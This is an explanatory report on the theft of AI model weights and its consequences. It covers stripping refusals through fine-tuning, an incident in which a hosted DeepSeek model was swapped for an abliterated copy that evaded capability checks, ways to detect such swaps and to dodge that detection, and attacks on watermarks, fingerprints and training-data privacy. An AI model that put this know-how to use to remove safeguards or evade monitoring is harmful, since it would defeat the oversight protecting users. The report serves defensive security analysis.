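A stolen model is only part of the system it came from. MITRE records a case from 2022 in which someone altered the logos on fake websites and fooled the part of a commercial phishing detector that checks for imitations of known brands. Other parts of the detector flagged the sites anyway. An attack rehearsed against one stolen model may also be caught if the developer has other checks in place.

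### Repairing the damage

Replacing credentials after a model theft keeps the thief from coming back, but it doesn't disable the stolen copy, which still behaves exactly like the model in use. Adversarial inputs that work on the copy will also work on the original until the developer changes the model or the system around it. The thief can also alter the copy or try to extract private data from it.

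Retraining gives the model new weights, but a new model that learns the same task from much the same data may keep many of the old weaknesses. The thief can then use the stolen copy as a substitute for the new model when designing attacks. Suppose the developer retrains the model in the small example and the weights become 0.7, −0.6 and 1.8, with the same bias. The altered input (0.8, 1.2, 0.8) now scores 0.28, so the old attack fails. But each weight has the same sign as before, so the thief can make the same changes slightly larger. Changing each input value by 0.3 instead of 0.2 lowers the score to −0.03, and the attack works again.

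Developers can do better with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples and their correct answers to the training data. The fast gradient sign method was invented partly for this purpose, since it can produce many examples with little computation. However, the experiments on gradient masking show that a model trained this way may resist examples built from its own gradients but still be fooled by examples built on another model, such as the stolen earlier version. A developer who retrains after a theft should therefore test the new model with attacks made on the old one.

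In response, BlackBerry retrained Cylance's model, added checks for tampering, enabled the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It began deploying the fix within three days. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. In September 2019, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

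The CERT Coordination Center advised companies to keep using other protections alongside AI, such as fixed rules and lists of known malware. This matters even more for large language models because retraining them is expensive. Fine-tuning is much cheaper but leaves many of the weights close to those the thief has. A developer can replace a separate filter more quickly than the model behind it, and a thief who took only the model can't test attacks on the new filter in private.

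## Running, altering and replacing a stolen model

A thief may simply want to use the copy rather than attack the original model. Someone who runs a stolen chatbot on their own machines needs no account and leaves no record that the developer can read. They can also retrain it until it stops refusing requests. An intruder who can change files on a company's servers, as well as read them, can replace the real model with an altered one.

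### What a private copy allows

Developers find much of the misuse of their models by monitoring their own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could see these operations, stop them and warn the authorities because the requests went through its systems. If the same people had been running a stolen copy on other servers, Anthropic would not have seen their requests.

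A thief who takes only the weights also avoids the separate filters around a chatbot. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but the thief can remove them. Security teams sometimes want to work without safeguards too, as Hugging Face did when those on commercial models blocked its investigation in July.

### What it costs to run

The thief still needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 is slightly too large for a server with eight B200 processors but fits on one with eight of the newer B300s, which together have more than 2 terabytes of memory. The memory left over holds the conversations in progress.

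How much each answer costs depends mostly on how busy the thief can keep the server:

**cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour**

Suppose the thief rents the eight processors for $5 an hour each, or $40 an hour in total. The speeds below are illustrations rather than measurements:

| How the thief uses the server | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
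|---|---|---|
| One conversation at a time | 50 | $222 |
| A moderate number at once | 741 | $15 |
| Many at once | 5,000 | $2.22 |

The middle row matches what Moonshot charged for K3's output when the model came out. Fortune (2026) lists that price beside those of some competitors:

| Model | Price per million output tokens, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | $50 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $15 |
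| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | $0.87 |

At $40 an hour, the server costs about $350,000 a year, which would buy 7 billion tokens from Fable. Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's size, but if Fable needed a server like this one, stealing it would be cheaper than paying for it only for a thief who used more than 7 billion tokens a year. Few individuals use that many. A thief who wants to save money would do better with a cheap open-weight model or someone else's stolen account. The better reasons to steal a model are to avoid monitoring and refusals, or to use a model that its developer won't sell to the thief.

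A thief who wants to offer the model to the public needs far more than one server. Demand for K3 forced Moonshot to pause new subscriptions within 48 hours of the release, according to Forkast. Export controls can also make the hardware hard to get. The United States bans sales to Chinese companies of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which use this generation of chips. Quartz (2026) reports that an American official has accused Moonshot of using GB300 systems in Thailand, so the ban may be easier to get around than it looks.

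Running a stolen model with a standard architecture takes little skill, because free programs can already perform its calculations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists several on the Hugging Face page for its V4.1-Flash model, and each needs only a few lines of instructions. Running a model with a secret architecture is harder, because the thief has to write software that performs the same calculations or copy the developer's software from an inference server.

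### Removing the refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests near the end of training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge and skills. Fine-tuning can undo this refusal training and leave the rest mostly intact. People routinely do this to public models. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers had labeled them with words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered them to refuse less. Together they had 22 million downloads in 30 days. Automated systems account for some of these, so the number of people who downloaded the models is probably much smaller.

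Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It offered at most a small advance in biology over other open-weight models.

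The result was reassuring about gpt-oss because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous even without refusals. We can infer little from it about a stolen leading model. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke through the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network. A thief who stole such a model and removed its refusals might get something close to what the institute tested.

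Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that later fine-tuning fails. Such a defense has to resist every way of retraining the model, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to how the attack was run could defeat this defense and a similar one.

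Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up better against fine-tuning. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material useful for making biological weapons. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as the other defenses could withstand. It did no measurable harm to the models' unrelated abilities.

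Filtering the training data works because it leaves no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back, so the attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a thief could supply it by connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering also works best for narrow subjects. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good chatbot, but a model that writes excellent software has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

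### The swap at Prime Intellect

In November 2026, an intruder replaced a model that the American company Prime Intellect was running for its customers. Prime Intellect rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* says that an unauthorized party swapped in an abliterated copy, one altered to suppress refusals, at 01:24 UTC on November 8. The copy stayed in place until 06:35 UTC on November 10, a little over 53 hours.

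The company later tested the altered weights on three collections of harmful requests:

| Test | Requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

Across the three, refusals fell from 92 percent to less than half a percent. The altered copy did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules, so a customer who checked the service with ordinary tests of ability would not have noticed the change.

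These figures measure how often the model refused, not how useful its answers would have been to a criminal. The harm also depends on who was using the service. Anyone who wanted an uncensored version of this model could already download one, so the swap gave them little. The customers at risk were companies that had built products on the service and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from their users.

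DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under a license that lets anyone alter it, and the intruder used an altered version that was already public. The intruder therefore didn't need to steal a model, but did need write access, which is permission to change what was running on the servers. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to services like this one, told the affected customers that the attacker had "administrative access". *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenRouter's email, which one customer had made public.

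Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded customers' questions or reached other models or clusters. It examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and recovered every version of the proxy (a program that relays traffic) that the intruder had installed. As Faisal notes, the company hasn't disclosed how the intruder got in or how many requests the altered model answered.

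The service kept no logs of customers' requests, which protected their privacy and left less for an intruder to steal. But without logs, Prime Intellect could not check the altered model's past answers, so it advised customers who relied on the model's refusals to review their own records from those days.

A closed model is harder to replace, because no altered version is available to download. An intruder with both read and write access could still do it, either by copying the weights, changing them elsewhere and bringing them back, or by altering them on the developer's machines. The replacement could be much subtler than the one at Prime Intellect, such as a model with a backdoor.

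Many programs need to read a model's weights, but very few need to change them. A developer can therefore give its inference servers read-only access and require two people to approve every new version. An administrator may be able to override both rules, so the developer also needs ways to detect that the weights have been swapped.

### How to notice a swapped model

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the file's hash completely, and modern hashing methods make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash. The developer calculates the hashes when it finishes the model. Each server then recalculates them before loading the files and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. Kimi K3 would need 96 hashes for its weights, one for each file.

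Safetensors files need this hash check as much as any others, because the format can't show whether the weights are the right ones. Some hosts convert a model to a different precision before running it, which changes every hash, so they have to record new ones after the conversion.

An intruder with administrator rights may be able to change the list of hashes or switch off the program that checks them. The list therefore belongs on a separate system, with a digital signature that the inference server can't produce. The intruder could also leave the files alone and send customers' requests to a different model, perhaps through a proxy. Checking the files on disk wouldn't reveal this. Confidential computing provides attestation, a signed report on the running software, which can catch some of these changes if the intruder can't get into the computer that checks the reports.

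A company can also test the model's behavior from outside, using an ordinary customer account. For a swap like the one at Prime Intellect, a few harmful requests would have been enough. Suppose a program sends five requests of the kind in JailbreakBench every hour and raises an alarm if the model answers at least three of them. The original answered 2 percent of these requests and the altered copy 99 percent. If each answer is independent of the others:

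- the original would set off a false alarm about once in 13,000 checks, or roughly twice in three years;
- the altered copy would slip through about once in 100,000 checks.

The company would almost certainly have known within about an hour instead of 53. This test works only if the intruder can't recognize the test account and send its requests to the original model. It reveals only the changes its requests were designed to find, so a backdoored model would pass.

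A broader check would be to recompute ordinary answers on a trusted copy of the model, the method that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for finding hidden data. A different model soon picks words that the real one would have been very unlikely to pick, whatever the subject. Customers of an open-weight service could run this check themselves, since they can download the same model, but they would have to know the service's settings and allow for small differences in hardware and rounding.

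### Marking a model to trace a theft

An owner who finds a model elsewhere may want to know whether it is theirs. A hash won't identify a copy that the thief has altered in any way, but a watermark, which is a message hidden in the weights, can survive some changes.

Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit message that recorded when and where a copy was made, for example in which data center. If each location had its own message, a leaked copy would show the owner where to look for the break-in. (Each location would then need its own list of hashes, too.)

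Like the malicious extension in *(A)iSpy*, their method spreads each bit over many weights. To hide one bit, the owner picks *R* weights at random and moves each up or down in a secret pattern by:

**change = 6σ ÷ √R**

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, which measures how much they typically vary. With 10,000 weights, each changes by 6σ ÷ 100, or 6 percent of the standard deviation. To read the bit, the owner adds up the same weights, reversing the sign of those that the pattern moved down. The 10,000 changes then all have the same sign and add up to 600σ, while the original weights mostly cancel out, leaving a random total of about 100σ. The signal is therefore about six times as strong as the noise, and this ratio stays the same however many weights the owner uses.

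Brown and colleagues also chose the changes to interfere as little as possible with the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights. The calculation took a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-center processor.

The researchers put the watermark in one layer of a small model and then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of the hidden bits were wrong afterward, and an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a program can repair mistakes, recovered the whole message. The paper describes a 511-bit code that could repair about seven errors, but 3 percent of 511 bits would be about 15 errors. The numbers fit if the researchers shortened the code to the 128-bit message and its 64 spare bits, since 3 percent of those 192 bits is about six errors.

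The bigger uncertainty is whether the watermark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, which Brown and colleagues did not test. Even a thief who didn't know about the watermark might retrain the model more heavily than they did when testing it. To repair a heavily compressed model, they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They call the watermark cheap and effective. It is cheap, but their evidence that it works covers only light fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove it.

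### Why scrambling the weights doesn't hide them

The same paper's "moving target" defense, in which the developer keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers, has a weakness that is useful to owners. In the simplest case, each of the two tables of weights is a single number. Suppose the numbers are 6 and 2, and the model uses only their product, 12. The developer can halve the first and double the second, giving 3 and 4. The new numbers look unrelated to the old ones, but their product is still 12.

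Real tables contain millions of numbers, and Brown and colleagues use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find what has stayed the same. It splits the product of the two tables into three parts:

**W_QᵀW_K = UΣVᵀ**

*Σ* lists how strongly the layer responds in each of its main directions, and *U* and *V* record what those directions are. These parts stay the same because the product never changes, so a thief can use them to line up pieces stolen on different days. The aligned pieces still aren't quite working weights. In a test on a single layer, the researchers therefore put the recovered layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a smaller related model and trained only the connections.

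An owner can use the same fact against a thief who has scrambled a copy to disguise it. The products have to stay nearly the same for the model to keep working, so the owner can compare them with the original's.

### Fingerprints the owner never planted

A comparison like this relies on a fingerprint, a feature that the model already has and other models don't. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same architecture and data. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's, and the *GPUBreach* attack used this similarity to recognize a model's family.

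Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test calculates the probability that two models would look so similar if their developers had trained them separately. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. They also developed a version for when someone has rearranged the weights or reused only some layers.

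These tests need the suspect model's weights, which the owner can get if the thief publishes them, as happened with NovelAI and LLaMA. If the thief only sells access, the owner has to recognize the model from its answers. One way is to train the model in advance to give unusual replies to certain secret questions, much as the *(A)iSpy* extension taught models its code words. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 such questions in a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse. Having many questions is useful because the owner reveals one each time it checks a suspect.

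In a later paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated many of them completely while keeping the models useful. Thieves control their copy's output, so they can filter out strange replies or substitute a slightly different word. Disguising the weights thoroughly is harder, because the thief has to do it without breaking the model.

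A thief could also distill the stolen model into a new one, which would have no watermark in its weights and no resemblance that these tests could detect. If the thief never publishes the copy or sells access to it, the owner has nothing to examine.

### How quickly a stolen copy loses its value

A stolen model doesn't get the improvements its developer makes after the theft. Kimi K3 came out in July and already has a successor. In October, DeepSeek released an update to V4.1-Flash that it said finishes tasks faster (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*). A thief who wants the improvements has to break in again or train the copy further.

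Free models also catch up with stolen ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a stolen leading model is better than anything free to download for roughly that long. A slow theft can use up much of that time. Under Brown's assumptions, hiding a compressed model in a chatbot's text answers would take 188 days, and by then free models might be nearly as good as the stolen one.

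Some uses of a stolen model last longer. It stays useful for rehearsing attacks as long as the original, or a closely related model, is in service. It may contain private data that doesn't go out of date, and a rival laboratory can study it for techniques to use in its next model. A thief also doesn't need the best model if an older one is good enough for the fraud or hacking they have in mind, though a free model may soon be good enough too.

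### The rival route and the case of Moonshot

A company can also try to distill another developer's model without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's outputs. This is common and often legitimate. According to Fortune, the American AI company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the first training data for its Inkling model. The dispute is about companies that distill models secretly and against the developer's terms.

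Anthropic has said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 16 billion tokens. Even at Fable's high price, those tokens would cost about $800,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model from scratch.

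The most prominent accusation came on July 22, 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Reuters (2026), "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. But Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3.

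Moonshot did not respond to Reuters that day, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, publicly pointed out that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Other researchers also criticized the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

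China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, an American research center.

Xia's timeline is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, because two weeks is far too short to design and train a model of that size. It is a weaker argument against the smaller claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time. It also doesn't apply to earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have queried for months.

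The American government and companies have since added to the accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, it names Moonshot and five others, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot at the end of the month. Anthropic's September report mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Distillation of Anthropic's strongest models is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but the report doesn't establish how much any of it contributed to K3.

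The best evidence of whether Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's models would be Anthropic's records of who asked its models what, together with Moonshot's training data, but neither is public. K3's weights are public, but they can't show this because a distilled model has its own weights. If Moonshot had stolen and altered Fable's weights, Anthropic could compare the two models and probably find the resemblance, but nobody has accused Moonshot of that.

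The US government thinks distillation gives an incomplete copy. A State Department cable from April, quoted by The Standard, says distilled models can look comparable on some tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted whether distilled models' abilities would hold up over time as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

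For a company that can train its own models, distillation may still be the better choice. It requires no break-in, the company can repeat it with each new release, and an accusation is hard to prove. Stealing the weights makes more sense for someone who needs the full abilities of a particular model, or who wants a model that outsiders can't query because its developer keeps it private.

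## Recovering private data from stolen models and embeddings

A thief who takes a model's weights but not its training data may still be able to recover some of it. Training leaves traces of individual examples in the weights, and a large model can memorize whole passages. The thief can try to make the model repeat them (extraction) or test whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Stored embeddings carry a similar risk because software can often turn them back into text.

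### Making a model repeat what it memorized

To extract a passage, an attacker usually gives the model the beginning and lets it continue. The software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the memorized text on one attempt and something else on the next. If the model produces the passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

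**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* = 0.001, an outsider needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of seeing the passage, and about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. The developer might notice that many similar prompts.

Someone with the weights can calculate *p* directly. They run the whole passage through the model once, read off the probability it gives to each token, and multiply. For a 50-token continuation:

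**p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀**

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. For *p* to reach 0.001, the model has to give each token a probability of about 0.87 on average, which is very high for ordinary prose.

The thief must already have the passage to do this calculation, so it can confirm that a model memorized a particular contract but can't reveal a contract the thief has never seen. To recover unseen text, the thief has to generate text from the model and search through it. Having the weights helps here too, because the thief can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, with no separate filter to block memorized text.

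*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used the calculation to measure how much 14 models had memorized from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books known to be in the training data of several models, including Meta's Llama. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001.

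By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But the average hid large differences between books. The table shows how much of two novels consisted of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability:

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
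| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The researchers then got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, instead of picking tokens at random. Their program also had to add the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

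Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The heavily memorized books were often famous, and the training data probably also included other copies and quotations of them. A private email might appear in that data only once. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can memorize, but it is a poor guide to how often a private record would be recovered.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows how much more the weights reveal than repeated prompting does. It compares books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, which the model can't have memorized. It counts a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent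 of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The model had about a 10⁻²¹ chance of generating the least likely memorized passages. An outsider making a thousand attempts a second would need longer than the age of the universe to produce one, but someone with the weights and the text could identify it as memorized in a single pass through the model.

Short matches are weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model can guess them. When the researchers gave the model OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages, it correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.8 percent of passages written after its training. A thief who gets a plausible name or sentence out of a model therefore can't be sure it is real.

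### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in a model's training data, but that can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on the records of its cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was used has learned that the person was diagnosed with cancer.

The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they have trained on. With black-box access, an attacker can look for unusually confident answers. With the weights, the attacker can also calculate the gradient for a record, which measures how the model's loss on that record changes with each weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, which pushes those examples' gradients toward zero. A small gradient therefore suggests that the model has trained on the record.

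Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained a network to recognize another model's training examples from their gradients. They tested it on image models and on models of shopping and hospital records. Half of the test records came from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model and data | Accuracy, black-box | Accuracy with gradients |
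|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, small photographs | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| DenseNet, small photographs | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% |

The gradients raised accuracy in every case, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. The outputs of the model's inner layers added almost nothing. The paper's introduction gives a much lower black-box accuracy for DenseNet, 54.5 percent, which would make the weights look more useful than the full results do.

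The attacker in these tests already knew half of the training data and used it to train the second network. A real thief might not have that data. In another version, the attacker had a mixture of records and didn't know which ones the model had trained on, and the attack's accuracy on DenseNet fell only to 71.2 percent.

Nasr and colleagues also tested models trained on one set of records and then fine-tuned on another. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning could tell the fine-tuning records from unseen ones with 67 to 72 percent accuracy. This matters for companies that fine-tune a public model on private data, because a thief who steals the fine-tuned model can download the public one.

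### The dispute over language models

Developers often train small models like these on the same data many times. Nasr and colleagues trained the hospital and shopping models for 100 passes. Developers of large language models often make only one pass through most of their text, which leaves a much fainter trace of each document in the model.

Several papers nevertheless reported good results on language models, but many of their tests were flawed. One widely used test, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. The two groups differ in topics and wording, so a program can separate them without looking at the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a simple word-counting program did this. It caught 94.7 percent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the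 newer ones, and far outperformed the best published attack.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using models whose developers had published their training data and its order. They took a partly trained model and compared the text already used to train it with the text scheduled for later in training. The developers had shuffled the text beforehand, so the two groups were alike.

AUC measures how well an attack identifies training documents. It is the chance that the attack gives a random training document a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than guessing. One of the six, MoPe, did no better than the rest even though it uses the model's weights, making small random changes to them and measuring the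 effect on the loss.

Stronger attacks find some evidence of whether a document was in a model's training data, but they require a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on different samples of the same data. By comparing how models trained with and without a document respond to it, an attacker can account for some documents being easier to predict than others.

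With one pass through the data, AUC stayed below 0.7. It didn't rise steadily with model size. A model with 85 million parameters scored 0.699, and one with about a billion scored 0.553. Repeating the data had a clearer effect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the most controlled test. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's original training in the published order, but swapped in new documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They could then compare their model with the original, which was trained on almost exactly the same text without the new documents.

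Even with this ideal comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main attack identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents. If an attacker checked 1,000 documents, two of which were in the training data, the attack would wrongly flag about ten and probably miss both training documents.

Two further results are less reassuring. Repeated documents were much easier to detect, as shown by a test on scientific papers with the same 1 percent rate of false alarms:

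| Copies in the training data | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These figures are rough, because each test of repeated papers used only about 100 pairs. Collections were much easier to detect than single documents. With a good reference model and similar unseen documents for comparison, 13 pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. A rival could use such a test to find out whether a laboratory had trained a model on a particular archive.

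Weights help with all of this because a thief can use them to compute the exact probability of every token, which many services don't show to customers. A thief who also steals an earlier snapshot of the model can use it as a reference. In Banaei and colleagues' test, this helped only a little, giving an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.767 for the ideal reference. Most of the evidence survived the full official fine-tuning that turned the model into a chatbot, with 89 percent of the average effect remaining.

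Membership inference is therefore a weak threat to someone whose record appeared once among trillions of tokens. It is probably a more serious threat to people whose records are in a small private dataset that a company used for several passes of fine-tuning, because those conditions are closer to the ones in which the attacks work well.

Wang and Luan note that an attacker can also reduce extraction to membership inference by generating a large amount of text, then using a membership test to pick out what the model memorized.

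### Turning embeddings back into text

Some companies store embeddings with an outside search service and keep the text to themselves, on the assumption that nobody can read a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their method, Vec2Text, works as follows:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses the text behind a stolen embedding.
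2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model the victim used.
3. A second language model compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the guess's embedding is nearly the same as the stolen one.

One method reconstructs text from its embedding by correcting its guesses over up to 50 rounds, keeping several guesses at each round. With GTR-base, a public embedding model, it recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, it exactly recovered 61 percent of short web passages and 8 percent of passages averaging 81 tokens, though its guesses for the longer passages still shared most of their words with the originals.

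The researchers also tried the method on hospital notes with fake patient names that other researchers had added. It recovered 89 percent of the full names but only 26 percent of the notes exactly. An attacker may not need an exact copy if the name and the illness are both readable.

Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral. They tested it on 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, using at most five rounds of correction and keeping one guess at a time.

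| Embedding model | Health questions and requests recovered exactly | General requests recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health texts were prompts for a chatbot, and many may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. The results are therefore weak evidence about medical records, but they are worrying for a company that stores embeddings of its users' questions. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

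White-box access adds less here than in the other attacks. Vec2Text only needs to send texts to the embedding model and see the resulting embeddings, and anyone can buy that kind of access to a commercial model. Stealing the embedding model matters mainly when a company has built its own and keeps it private. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all published attacks need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. Zero2Text, a recent method, only needs to query the model and requires no training or leaked texts.

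### Which defenses survive the theft

A developer can't change a copy that a thief already has, so only measures taken before or during training still protect the data in it:

| Defense | Does it still work once the weights are gone? |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates before training | Yes, but it only reduces the risk |
| Differential privacy during training | Yes, within its mathematical limit |
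| Deleting logs before training on them | Yes |
| Deleting logs after training on them | No, because the weights may still hold some of them |
| Limiting queries or filtering answers | No |
| Encrypting stored embeddings | Yes, if the thief doesn't also have the key |

**Removing duplicates.** The results for repeated papers suggest that cutting eight copies of a document to one would make it far harder to detect. The text should also be harder to extract, since models memorize repeated text more. Developers also have to look for near-copies, such as the same email quoted in every reply. Removing duplicates can't protect a document that the model memorizes from a single copy.

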